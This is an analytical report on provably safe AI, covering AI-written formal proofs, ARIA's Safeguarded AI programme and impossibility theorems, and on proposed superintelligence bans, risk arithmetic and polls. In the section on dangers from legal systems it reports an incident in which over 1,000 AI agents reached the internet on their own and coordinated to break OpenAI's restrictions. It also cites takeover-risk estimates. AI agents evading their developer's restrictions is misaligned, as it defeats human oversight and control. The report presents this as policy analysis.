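Tegmark and Omohundro use the language of certainty. They write that "no matter how superintelligent an AI is, it can't do what is provably impossible", without Ammann's caution about new physics. They also call mathematical proof the only source of absolutely trustworthy information. In a 2023 talk also called *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark said he wanted harm to be impossible under the laws of physics. But he ended by proposing a law that would require "quantitative safety bounds at least", and compared it to the rules on drug side effects, which tolerate some risk. The 2023 paper also mentions proofs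 that the probabilities of bad outcomes are below set limits, but only in its list of future projects.

Dalrymple and colleagues are more careful in their 2024 framework. They include probability bounds in their definition and recommend defense in depth and a mix of research approaches. In the discussion of *Provably Safe AI*, Omohundro accepts that programs involving chance often allow only a bound on the probability of failure, and that any proof of security applies to a specified class of attackers. So the leading proponents no longer promise zero risk, and they may never have done so consistently.

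The word "guaranteed" still suggests certainty. One commenter on Ammann's post, who works on the approach, calls the name a misnomer because they see the approach as a source of several imperfect layers of protection. Hatfield-Dodds writes that monitoring a running system "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". This objection doesn't apply to a conditional guarantee, since the monitor checks whether the condition holds. But he had attended the workshop where the framework was drafted and had turned down an offer to be a co-author. If the word suggests certainty even to him, it probably does to voters and donors too, although there seems to be no published study of how they interpret it.

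A 2025 post, *beliefs about formal methods and ai safety*, explains that a proof of correct software gives assurance that the program matches its specification, but not that the specification matches the world. A certificate could state its conditions in plain language so that a buyer would know what to inspect. The tank's might read: "This tank will stay below 10 bar as long as the gauge is accurate to 0.2 bar, the pump adds no more than 0.3 bar a second and stops within a second, and nothing else raises the pressure."

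## How much of the promise of provably safe AI has been delivered?

Certificates like the tank's already exist for some real systems, though few of those systems are AI. Proofs are easiest for ordinary software, because a program's code largely determines what it will do. Controllers for physical machines are harder, since the proof also needs a model of the machine. Neural networks are harder still, and a general AI acting in the open world is the hardest case. Since 2024, progress has been very fast for ordinary software but hard to find for general AI.

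### From person-years to weeks

For years, seL4 was the standard example of verified software. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls what other programs may do. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025) reports that the proof took 20 person-years and ran to 200,000 lines, for 8,700 lines of code. Few projects could manage 23 lines of proof for every line of code. But the effort produced real protection. In *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann cites a project by DARPA, the US military's research agency, in which seL4 and other verified components withstood sustained test attacks on real systems, including a piloted helicopter.

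In *Prediction*, Kleppmann (2025) forecast that AI would make proofs easy enough to produce for verification to go mainstream. Verification had largely gone mainstream within a year. In September 2026, Anthropic's model Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, a statement about whole numbers that Andrew Wiles first proved in 1995. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026), Claude worked largely on its own for 11 days and wrote 13 million lines.

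A month later Anthropic and Theorem, a verification company, announced that Claude had proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are code that many programs share. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) adds that Claude found bugs that had gone undetected for years. The project took a few weeks. Even if all 15 authors worked full time for a month, the total would be little more than one person-year.

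However, the comparison with seL4 overstates what the new work achieved. The seL4 proof shows that the kernel meets its specification, while the new proofs show only that certain programs don't crash, which is a much weaker property.

### What one of these proofs covers

Each proof began as a fuzz test, a small program that feeds random data to a library and reports any crash. Anthropic and Theorem turned the expected result of the test into a mathematical statement about the compiled program, the version a chip runs. Claude then wrote a proof, and a program called Rocq checked it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) gives the conditions.

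| The proof covers | The proof leaves out |
|---|---|
| 239 entry points, the places where the tests pass data to the 123 libraries | Code that those tests never reach |
| Crashes, memory errors and failed checks that programmers wrote into the code | Wrong results from a program that exits normally |
| Every input under 64 MB | Larger inputs |
| A program that does one thing at a time on a modelled RISC-V chip | Programs that run several tasks at once, other kinds of chip, and real chips that differ from the model |
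| Linux as the model describes it, with a fixed amount of memory | Faults in Linux itself |

Under those conditions, the guarantee is far stronger than any that testing could provide. The number of possible inputs under 64 MB is more than 150 million digits long, so testers could never try more than a tiny fraction of them.

Some of the proofs apply only to code that Claude first patched, so they don't protect anyone still running the old version. Claude could not prove some other targets, and Anthropic is publishing the specifications for these so that others can try.

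The most important gap is in the second row. A password-checking library that accepts a blank password would exit normally, so it could pass the proof. This is a logic bug, meaning that the software breaks an implicit rule about how it should work. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) reports a test of four ways of using language models to find such bugs, in which the simplest methods worked best. Searching can find bugs but can't show that none remain. To prove that, somebody would have to write down every implicit rule.

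Other engineers are working on the remaining gaps. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presents a proof about a complete program running on x86, a kind of chip that is much more widely used than RISC-V but harder to model. Like Anthropic's proof, it is about the compiled program, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

But Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, points out that people must still trust the models of the chip and of Linux. Keles, a programmer who is optimistic about verification, wants engineers to stop calling software "formally verified" and to say which properties they have verified. Even seL4 has had bugs. When proofs took years, experts examined each one closely, and a researcher who proved something trivial would have lost their reputation. Keles guesses that AI has since multiplied the amount of supposedly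 verified software a thousandfold, far more than experts could examine that closely. The proofs for the 123 libraries alone run to 180 million lines according to Smith (2026), in *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs*, and to a billion according to Keles. A checker can handle either amount, but people still have to judge whether the theorems are worth proving.

### Britain's attempt to build a gatekeeper

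Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), aimed to extend such guarantees to physical systems and then to powerful AI. The tank's gatekeeper was one simple rule, whereas ARIA wanted its gatekeeper to be an AI system that would understand and reduce the risks of other AI agents. Innovate UK KTN's *Safeguarded AI* compares the intended guarantees to those people expect of nuclear power and passenger aviation.

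The programme began in 2024 with three parts. The first was to develop the mathematics and software tools, the second to give a non-profit £18 million to develop the machine learning, and the third to apply the results to problems such as running energy networks, clinical trials and telecommunications. ARIA hoped that successful demonstrations would build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind verified gatekeepers.

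In November 2025, shortly before applications for the £18 million closed, ARIA cancelled the machine-learning part and moved the money to the tools. David Dalrymple, the programme's director and the guaranteed safe AI framework's lead author, explained the decision in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025). The latest commercial models had all been more capable than he expected, and he thought many of the abilities ARIA was about to pay for would soon arrive anyway. He had already judged it more likely than not that no team would win the £18 million.

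The cancellation is therefore not evidence that the mathematics failed. But events also undermined two of the programme's assumptions about the world, which matters more to anyone hoping for a guarantee against catastrophe, because a gatekeeper cannot protect people from an AI that runs without one. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, the plan for physical applications relied on the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available, and recent progress had falsified it. ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for those applications. In the programme's second thesis, published in May 2026, Ammann writes that a timely international consensus on gatekeepers has also become less likely.

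Ammann, who now directs the programme, aims instead to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. Fleets of AI agents would write both software and proofs about it. Dalrymple's leading idea for a first demonstration was a verified firewall for the internet connections that power grids, water systems and air traffic control now use. The thesis still lists energy grids and medical devices as later targets. Teams from the first round of physical applications are finishing their projects. One interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of those chains. This work is useful groundwork, but it is still far from producing a controller with a certificate.

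ARIA's *funding opportunities* page lists £20 million for the cybersecurity work, with about £2.5 million to £3.5 million for each of three to six teams. A separate team will attack what they build, which is a good check on whether the specifications left something out. The latest version of ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page, from early December 2026, lists the call as open on a rolling basis, with the first-round winners still to be announced. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

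### A bet on an unpickable lock

A bet made in 2024 gives a rough measure of progress on physical guarantees. Goldhaber and Omohundro's post on provably safe AI suggested several projects, including a mechanical lock with a proof that nobody could pick it. In the comments, Hatfield-Dodds, the critic of the framework, offered to bet that some of the projects would fail. Omohundro declined, saying he was arguing that the projects should happen, not predicting that they would. A co-author of the framework accepted the bet on the lock, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

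Hatfield-Dodds wins at the end of 2026 unless somebody has produced a verified design and made at least three matching locks. If somebody has, experts get until the end of 2027 to pick one, with access to the design. He loses if they make credible attempts and fail. If nobody makes a credible attempt, the bet is cancelled and each side gives half its stake to charity.

The co-author later put their own chance of winning below 10%, because no suitable project had started in the following six months. At the bet's odds, they needed a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, to break even. By early December 2026 the bet was unresolved and nobody seemed to have announced such a lock, so Hatfield-Dodds will almost certainly win.

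His victory would be weak evidence about whether an unpickable lock is possible, since it seems that nobody seriously tried to make one. It would show that people discussed the idea more than they worked on it. The commenters also ran into the specification problem when they tried to define "pick". One thought that opening the lock with a custom-built device should probably count, unless the device was something like a robot arm that took the master key out of Hatfield-Dodds's pocket.

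### Proofs about neural networks

To prove something about a neural network directly, a verifier can calculate the range of possible outputs from the range of possible inputs, but the calculated range is often far too wide. Omohundro gives the example of the formula x − x, which always equals zero. If x can be anything from 0 to 1, a simple verifier treats the two x's as unrelated and calculates a range of −1 to 1.

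Splitting the range into ten parts narrows the answer to between −0.1 and 0.1. But for a network with 1,000 inputs, even splitting each input's range in half gives the verifier 2^1000 combinations to check, a number with 302 digits. Better methods keep track of how the quantities are related, but the computation they need can also grow very quickly. Another commenter on the post argued that for a language model with hundreds of billions of parameters, the calculated range would be too wide to be useful.

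Ammann accepts that a direct proof may be out of reach for a neural network that controls a power grid, and proposes searching for a certificate that is easier to check. Suppose a network heats a room, and from any starting temperature, one minute of its control cuts the gap between the room's temperature and the target by at least 10%. The room must then settle at the target. If it starts 10 degrees away, it will be within 0.02 degrees after an hour. The verifier needs to check only one minute from each starting temperature. For a power grid, the gap would be a complicated formula over thousands of quantities, so Ammann would train an AI to find the formula and keep the checker small.

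Under Omohundro and Tegmark's plan, an AI writes ordinary code together with a proof. This avoids most of the problem, because only the code is deployed, so nobody has to verify the network. In November 2025 Tegmark reported that AI succeeded at 82% of such tasks in Dafny, a programming language designed for verification, but only 27% in Lean. The later Fermat proof, written in Lean, suggests that the 27% figure is already out of date.

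This works when an ordinary program can do the job. Omohundro argues that an AI that can't supply a proof should not act in a dangerous setting. The commenter who had criticised the calculated ranges replied that applying this rule to every potentially dangerous use of AI would make developers hopelessly uncompetitive. The rule may be right, but a developer who ignores it gains an advantage, so it would need the kind of international agreement that Ammann now considers less likely.

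### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Some researchers go further and argue that complete guarantees are mathematically impossible. *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity* (Hasan, 2026) bases this argument on Kolmogorov complexity, which measures the information in a string of digits by the length of the shortest program that prints it. A string of a million zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it. A record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has a complexity of about a million bits, because it has no pattern that would allow a much shorter program.

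Hasan treats a single AI decision as a long string that records the situation, the AI's output and the policy the AI should follow. The theorem states that for any fixed verifier that never proves anything false, there is a complexity threshold such that the verifier can't prove both that a string complies with the policy and that the string's complexity exceeds the threshold.

To see why, suppose a verifier could prove both things about some string, with a threshold of 10 million bits. We could then write a program that goes through every possible proof in order, stops at the first one of this kind and prints the string. The program would contain the verifier's rules, which might take a million bits, and the number 10 million, which takes 24 bits. A program of about a million bits would therefore print a string that supposedly needs more than 10 million bits, which is a contradiction.

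The problem comes entirely from the claim about complexity. The mathematician Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that a formal system can't prove that something's complexity exceeds a certain threshold, whatever else it can prove. But a safety verifier doesn't need to prove that a decision is complex. If the policy is that a car must stay below 50 km/h, the verifier only has to check the chosen speed, however complicated the street scene. The speed limit is therefore a counterexample to the claim in Hasan's abstract that compliant decisions above the threshold cannot be certified, and the theorem doesn't establish that claim.

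An older result does rule out a universal verifier. Suppose a verifier could correctly classify every program as safe or unsafe. We could then write a program that runs this verifier on its own code, does something harmful if the verdict is "safe", and otherwise stops. Either verdict would be wrong. Any verifier that never makes a mistake must therefore leave some programs without a verdict, including this one, which would be harmless but have no certificate.

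These theorems rule out a promise to certify every safe AI, but not a promise to build one AI that has a certificate. Engineers need a proof only for the system they intend to use, and if they can't find one they can redesign the system, as programmers do when they patch code to make a proof work. This means they will reject some systems that would have been safe. Hasan also favours attaching a separate proof to each output instead of relying on one verifier for everything.

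### Exact statements and vague ones

Progress has depended on how precisely people can state what they want to prove. Fermat's Last Theorem can be stated in one line, and "this program exits normally" has a precise meaning. Nobody has an equally precise version of "this AI will not cause a catastrophe". Tolmach and Klaus, who work for a company that sells verification, write in *The proof is in the spec* (2026) that as proofs become easier to produce, the bottleneck moves to specifications and models. For a general AI acting in the open world, specifications and models were the bottleneck from the start, so easier proofs have helped much less.

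Hopes for proof have not exceeded what is feasible for the narrow goal of secure software. If anything, they were too low, since ARIA changed its plans because AI had improved faster than it expected. Hopes for the broad goal of a guaranteed safe general AI are far ahead of what is feasible. Three years after Tegmark and Omohundro called proof the only path to controllable AGI, there is still no specification or world model for such a system, and no agreement to require one. ARIA, at least, moved its funding away from the broad goal despite its appeal.

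Success at the narrow goal could still make the broad one look closer than it is. Suppose AI poses a 10% risk of catastrophe, a fifth of that risk involves an AI breaking into computers, and half of those break-ins depend on memory errors. Proofs that removed every memory error from every program in the world would lower the risk by at most one percentage point, to 9%, and by less if the AI exploited logic bugs instead. That would be a large benefit for the effort, but it would eliminate only the risk from memory errors.

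## How much risk would a pause or a ban leave in place?

A ban on superintelligence would avoid the need to define safe behaviour for such a machine and prove that it behaves safely. But lawmakers would have to define what they were banning, catch anyone who built it anyway, and decide when, if ever, the ban should end. The main proposals of 2025 and 2026 differ widely on all three points.

### What the proposals would forbid

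The Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence open letter that the Future of Life Institute launched in October 2025, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it will be done "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports it. The letter names no enforcer and has no legal force. One signatory, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

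The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published a much more detailed draft of an international agreement in November 2025. Under the draft, a coalition led by the United States and China would forbid AI training runs that use more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, about a twentieth of what OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 is thought to have needed. Members would also monitor smaller runs, track AI chips, and outlaw research that leads towards superintelligence.

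The American bill combines a ban with a pause. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced it on 23 September 2026. According to *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026), it would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, and any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. The pause would start at once and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department. *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (Roll Call, 2026) adds that they would have to submit plans before developing a system and get approval before releasing it.

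The British bill comes from the campaign group ControlAI, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it on 8 September 2026. The group's full draft, the *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, defines superintelligence as any AI that can seriously damage national security because it can neutralise or get round the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. Individuals who develop, deploy or operate such a system could go to prison for life.

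| Proposal | What it would forbid | Who would enforce it | When it would end | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statement on Superintelligence | Developing superintelligence | Not stated | After scientific consensus on safety and strong public support | Open letter |
| MIRI's draft agreement | Training above 10^24 operations, and research leading towards superintelligence | Member states and an international body | No fixed date, but the body could change the limits | No government has adopted it |
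| American bill: the ban | Building or deploying superintelligence | A new Department of AI | Never | Before Congress |
| American bill: the pause | Developing systems trained with 10^25 operations or more | The same department | When the department has staff and rules | Before Congress |
| British bill | Superintelligence, and AI that largely automates AI research | The Home Secretary | No end date | Before Parliament, without government support |

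Neither bill is likely to become law soon. *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence and create Department* (Cappelletti, 2026) says the American bill "faces long odds" in a Republican-controlled Congress. If it hasn't passed when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. In Britain, bills from individual MPs very rarely pass, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister to support the British bill, but the government refused. Parliament had scheduled the next debate for 13 November. The government is exploring narrower measures against risks to national security, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

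The definitions affect how much risk each law would leave. An inspector can count the operations in a training run, but can't safely test whether an AI could defeat the army. ControlAI's draft therefore also regulates "precursors", the abilities and research that would bring superintelligence closer. Developers would have to take precautions against improving an AI's ability to hack computers, manipulate people, acquire money or develop weapons without human direction. The draft would forbid work on AI that does AI research largely by itself and set the same maximum penalty as for superintelligence.

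In case prevention fails, the draft would also require the Home Secretary to keep plans for responding to a superintelligence built in Britain or abroad, and to rehearse them every six months. The precautions against precursors need only give "a reasonable degree of assurance", which allows for some risk.

### Countries that refuse to join

A national ban stops work only inside one country, and ControlAI's draft exempts activities wholly abroad. Cappelletti reports that, in the United States, a central argument against sweeping restrictions is that China would carry on while American companies slowed down. President Trump describes AI as a race, and told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

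Advocates answer that a national ban is only a start. Both bills would require their governments to seek an international ban, and *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of Sanders and Casar's bill, also calls for export controls. Sanders compares the task to the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. A guest commentary from RUSI, a British defence think tank, argues that it is in no state's interest for anyone to build an uncontrollable technology that could strip every state of its sovereignty.

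That argument should persuade a government that believes superintelligence would be uncontrollable. But a government that expects to control it may want to build it before a rival does, even if it would rather nobody built it. Some laboratory heads are in a similar position. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies had paused too. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said he favoured trying to slow down if other countries also did. Both offers depend on being able to check what competitors are doing.

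An incomplete agreement could still help. In a House of Lords debate in January 2026, reproduced by Parallel Parliament (2026), a speaker said that existing weapons treaties, though imperfect, have "demonstrably made the world safer". The same speaker praised Britain's 14-day limit on experiments with human embryos, which helped set a global standard long before scientists could exceed it. A limit is easier to agree on before anyone has invested in crossing it, but several of the world's richest companies have already invested heavily in superintelligence.

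### Secret projects and better algorithms

A country could also join an agreement and cheat. The main safeguard is that training a powerful AI takes a great many chips, which inspectors can count. MIRI's draft would require members to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, a widely used AI chip. If each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a hidden cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach the limit of 10^24 operations, while a hidden warehouse of 1,600 would need 18 days. Inspectors could therefore miss some chips without defeating the agreement, but they would have to find a warehouse of that size.

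ControlAI's draft would require the largest suppliers of computing power to keep a list of their customers. Inspectors could enter business premises and test an AI system without its developer watching, and employees could report offences anonymously. These measures would make a large project hard to hide from an honest government. They would be much less able to expose a project that the government itself was hiding, so an international agreement would need inspectors from other countries.

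Counting chips also becomes less useful as algorithms improve, because developers can get the same ability from fewer operations. Suppose training a dangerous system takes 10^27 operations today, and the number needed falls by two thirds each year. A developer could train it with 10^25 operations, the American threshold, after a little over four years, and with 10^24, the most that MIRI's draft allows, after a little over six. If the number fell by only a fifth each year, reaching those levels would take about 21 and 31 years.

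This is why MIRI's draft restricts research as well as training, and why the British draft forbids work on automated AI research. Both restrictions could slow the improvement, but research is harder to police than hardware. A researcher can work out a better algorithm on a whiteboard, and nobody can confiscate it once it is published. Regulators could also lower the threshold each year, but it would eventually cover computers that people use for ordinary purposes.

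A ban must therefore withstand threats that grow over time. Even if its chance of collapsing stayed at 1.8% a year, it would have about a 70% chance of lasting 20 years and a 48% chance of lasting 40, so any estimate of whether a ban will hold should include a time period.

### What happens when the pause ends

The American pause could be short, since it would end when the department had staff and rules. The remaining risk would then depend on how good the rules were. As the model of pausing science discussed earlier shows, delay alone does not make the eventual system safer, so the benefit depends on what people do with the time.

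Advocates of MIRI's approach want a halt to give research on controlling AI time to catch up, and some hope that scientists will learn to enhance human intelligence before anyone builds superintelligence. They don't think anyone has to set the conditions for ending the halt today, because an international body would know more later and could relax the limits when developers began to produce credible safety cases.

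Critics reply that the most useful safety research may need AI systems more powerful than a halt would allow. They would keep building more capable systems for as long as people could confidently control them, and use those systems to speed up the research. Supporters of a full halt suspect that any AI able to solve the hard parts of the safety problem would already be too dangerous to trust. Whoever is right, the length of a pause is a poor measure of its value, because a two-year pause that produced a reliable way of controlling AI would be worth more than a twenty-year pause that didn't.

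### Dangers from systems that stay legal

A law against superintelligence leaves weaker systems legal, and some of those are already hard to control. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, an announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, describes an incident that came to light in July 2026, in which more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and coordinated to break the company's restrictions. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover it. The announcement also warns that people could use AI to develop biological weapons that kill tens of millions, which would not require a superintelligence either.

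The sponsors propose regulating these systems too. Casar told reporters that the American bill also bans systems with certain warning signs, such as the ability to help design weapons, deceive people or modify their own functions. The new department would monitor the most advanced systems and supervise the removal of dangerous abilities. In Britain, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop an activity for up to six months at a time, even if the developer had broken no law.

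A broader definition leaves fewer dangerous systems legal, but it also forbids more useful ones. The summary that Sanders and Casar published on 3 September described a ban on any AI that *matches* human performance across a broad range of tasks. Some people would say that today's best models already do. The bill that appeared three weeks later would ban only systems that beat human performance in most domains or tasks. This narrower ban would forbid fewer useful systems but leave more to the new department's rules, which would reduce the risk without eliminating it.

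### A ban that holds and a campaign for one

An example with illustrative figures shows how much these weaknesses matter. Suppose the baseline risk of existential catastrophe from AI is 20%. A campaign has a 30% chance of getting governments to adopt a ban, and would-be builders have no other reason to stop. An adopted ban has a 70% chance of holding. The risk is 3% if the ban holds, mostly because of AI systems that remain legal and whatever happens when the ban ends, and 25% if it breaks.

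If governments adopt the ban, the risk is 0.7 × 3% + 0.3 × 25%, or 9.6%. There is a 70% chance that they never adopt it and the risk stays at 20%. With the campaign, the overall risk is therefore 0.3 × 9.6% + 0.7 × 20%, or about 17%. The campaign reduces the risk by about three percentage points, compared with 17 for a ban that holds.

Someone else might think the baseline risk is 90%. They would expect a risk of 10% if the ban holds and 90% if it breaks, but agree about the chances that it is adopted and that it holds.

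| | Baseline of 20% | Baseline of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if the ban holds | 3% | 10% |
| Risk if the ban breaks | 25% | 90% |
| Risk once governments adopt the ban | 9.6% | 34% |
| Risk with a campaign for the ban | 16.9% | 73.2% |
| Reduction from a ban that holds | 17 points | 80 points |
| Reduction from a campaign | 3.1 points | 16.8 points |

Suppose the same money and effort could instead go to better safeguards that cut the risk by five percentage points. The person with the 20% baseline should choose the safeguards, and the person with the 90% baseline should choose the campaign. They disagree even though both value every point of risk reduction equally, with no premium for certainty. An enthusiastic supporter of a ban may therefore just have a higher estimate of the danger.

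The baseline has this effect only if safeguards don't remove more risk when the baseline is higher. Safeguards that removed a quarter of any risk would cut a 20% risk by five percentage points and a 90% risk by 22.5, so both people should prefer them to the campaign. But people who put the risk at 90% usually do so because they expect safeguards to fail, so they are unlikely to expect such a large reduction.

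Both people would overestimate the campaign's effect about fivefold if they valued it as though it were a ban that holds. In this example, raising the chance of adoption by one percentage point removes only about 0.1 percentage points of risk at the 20% baseline, which could still be an excellent return on a modest donation.

### How a pause could make things worse

In the 20% example, a broken ban leaves a 25% risk, compared with 20% for no ban. One reason is that chip factories could keep working while developers waited. If the world's stock of computing power doubled every year, it would be 32 times as large after a five-year pause. When the pause collapsed, a developer could make years of progress in one jump, and people would have no time to learn from smaller failures along the way.

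A ban could also change who builds the first superintelligence. Secret projects and countries outside the agreement would gain the lead once law-abiding companies stopped, and they might be less careful about safety. If the ban had also held back safety research, nobody would be much better prepared for the system they built.

Advocates can reasonably reply that if a pause ends by agreement, the limits can be raised slowly. Monitoring chip production and use as well as training, as MIRI's draft agreement would, can also limit the build-up of chips. But neither precaution helps much if a major power suddenly withdraws. Researchers who have tested such agreements in war games report that the agreements often break down.

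A ban that might break is worth adopting only if it is likely enough to hold. If the risk is 3% when the ban holds and 25% when it breaks, adopting it lowers the risk below 20% as long as its chance of holding is above 23%. For the person with the 90% baseline, any chance of holding is enough, because they don't think a broken ban would increase the risk.

### Estimates of risk under cooperation

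The example's numbers are invented, but one researcher has published his own estimates of how far cooperation might lower the risk. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, compares five situations, from the greatest political will to the least:

- **Plan A:** strong international cooperation gives the world about ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled approach to very powerful AI.
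- **Plan B:** the US government secures a lead of one to three years and uses it for safety.
- **Plan C:** the leading company spends its own lead of two to nine months on safety.
- **Plan D:** a small team inside a company does what it can with limited computing power and little support.
- **Plan E:** almost nobody makes a dedicated effort.

Greenblatt puts the risk of an AI takeover at 75% under Plan E and 7% under Plan A, so he expects substantial risk to remain even after Plan A's decade of cooperation. Unlike a ban, Plan A ends with people building very powerful AI, so the 7% includes the danger that a permanent ban is meant to avoid. The estimate leaves out other dangers, such as people using AI to make weapons.

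The 68-point difference shows how much Greenblatt thinks political will matters, but an advocate could not expect to gain all 68 points by campaigning for Plan A, because the campaign might fail or get only as far as Plan B. Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on improving Plans C and D, although Plan A leaves the least risk. His advice, like the ban arithmetic, depends on both the chance of getting a plan and the risk it would leave.

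These are one person's judgements, made before the rapid progress of 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's newer survey offers a rough comparison, since its experts also associated slower progress with less risk. But progress might be slow because the technology turned out to be difficult, so we can't infer from the survey what would happen if governments deliberately slowed progress.

Some participants in the debate see little practical difference between Plan A and MIRI's full halt. Both need the same control over chips and the same trust between rivals, and a government that achieved Plan A would need to do little more to reach a halt. The main disagreement is whether the agreement would last long enough for a slower approach to work. Someone who expects the agreement to collapse within ten years will want to use those years to make the next systems safer, since a plan that needs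 thirty years would probably never finish.

### What a delay would cost

Safer AI could cure diseases and make people richer, and each year of delay would postpone those benefits. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose superintelligence, if it went well, would prevent a tenth of those deaths. A ten-year delay would then lead to 60 million more deaths. With 8.1 billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk means 81 million expected deaths, so the delay would be worth it if it lowered the risk by more than about 0.7 percentage points.

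If superintelligence would prevent half of all deaths, a year's delay would lead to as many expected deaths as a 0.37-percentage-point increase in extinction risk. In the 20% example, adopting the ban lowers the risk by 10.4 points, enough to justify a delay of up to 28 years. Someone who put the baseline risk at 1% could not justify even a three-year delay, because no measure could lower the risk by more than one point. Counting future generations would strengthen the case for waiting, because extinction would prevent all of them from existing.

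This calculation assumes that all the benefits have to wait for superintelligence. Casar stressed that the bill would not pause every AI system and said he was excited about AI's potential for medical breakthroughs. The Future of Life Institute similarly wants companies to build controllable tools for specific problems in health and energy. The more those tools can do, the fewer benefits a ban would delay. But the 10^25 threshold applies to the size of a training run, whatever the system is for, so it could also hold up a large medical model that posed little danger.

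Existential catastrophe includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects as well as extinction, so a permanent ban might itself be one if superintelligence could one day be safe and would greatly improve the future. Supporters of MIRI's approach accept this and want people to build superintelligence eventually, when they know how to do it safely. The American ban has no provision for lifting it at that point, so a later Congress would have to repeal it.

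## Do supporters treat a pause or ban as if it removed the risk?

Supporters of a ban overvalue certainty if their support depends on the ban bringing the risk to zero. Pollsters could look for this by checking whether support jumps when they describe the ban as leaving no risk instead of a 1% risk, or whether support holds steady when they add that the ban has a 30% chance of collapsing.

No pollster seems to have tried either. The closest result comes from Noetel's Australian survey, which found 80% support for a ten-year delay that would still leave a 0.5% risk of catastrophe. American polls on pauses and bans include no risk figures, so they provide only indirect evidence.

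### What the September polls asked

The American bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause other advanced AI. Within a week of its announcement, Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, asked more than 1,300 likely voters about it. According to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026), 68% supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Support ranged from 63% among Republicans to 72% among Democrats.

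The 68% covers the pause and the ban together, so it doesn't show how many people wanted the ban. Someone who only wanted a regulator with clear rules had a reason to say yes, because the pause would last until that regulator existed. People asked whether they support or oppose a single bill may also compare it with what they expect to happen without it, which for many could be no regulation.

Many respondents chose milder answers when pollsters offered them. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, a poll from the same month, found that most Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, although most also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. Anyone who held both views was willing to accept some risk.

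AP-NORC, a polling centre run by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, interviewed 2,140 adults in late September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, 8% too slowly (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*), and 27% at about the right pace (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). None of the three answers was about a pause or a ban, and someone who finds the pace too fast may want only stricter testing.

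The number of answers offered also matters. In February 2026 Pew added a "not sure" option, and *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* reports that 63% chose "too quickly", almost the same as AP-NORC's figure. But only 19% chose "about the right pace", and 16% were unsure. The poll in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) had only two answers. 77% wanted companies to create AI slowly and get it "right the first time", and 23% wanted them to develop it quickly, even if that meant mistakes. The first answer combines going slowly with making no mistakes, so people may have chosen it because they wanted delay, perfection or both.

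### What happens when there is a middle option

The best evidence comes from a poll that compared a ban with different alternatives. The AI Policy Institute, an AI policy research and polling group, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 through opt-in online panels. Its report, *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), describes a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's, lasting until research proves them safe.

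| Choice offered | Chose the ban | Chose the alternative |
|---|---|---|
| A ban on more powerful AI, or no regulation | 63% | 17% |
| A ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory safety standards | 21% | 66% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with no AI rules | 57% | 21% |
| A ban on local data centres, or data centres with AI guardrails | 38% | 47% |

*The remaining respondents were not sure.*

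If the same people answered the first two questions, at least two thirds of those who chose the ban over no regulation did not choose it over standards. These choices are consistent for anyone who ranks standards first, a ban second and no regulation last. The AI Policy Institute interprets support for a ban mainly as a refusal to leave AI unregulated, and the data-centre answers fit that interpretation.

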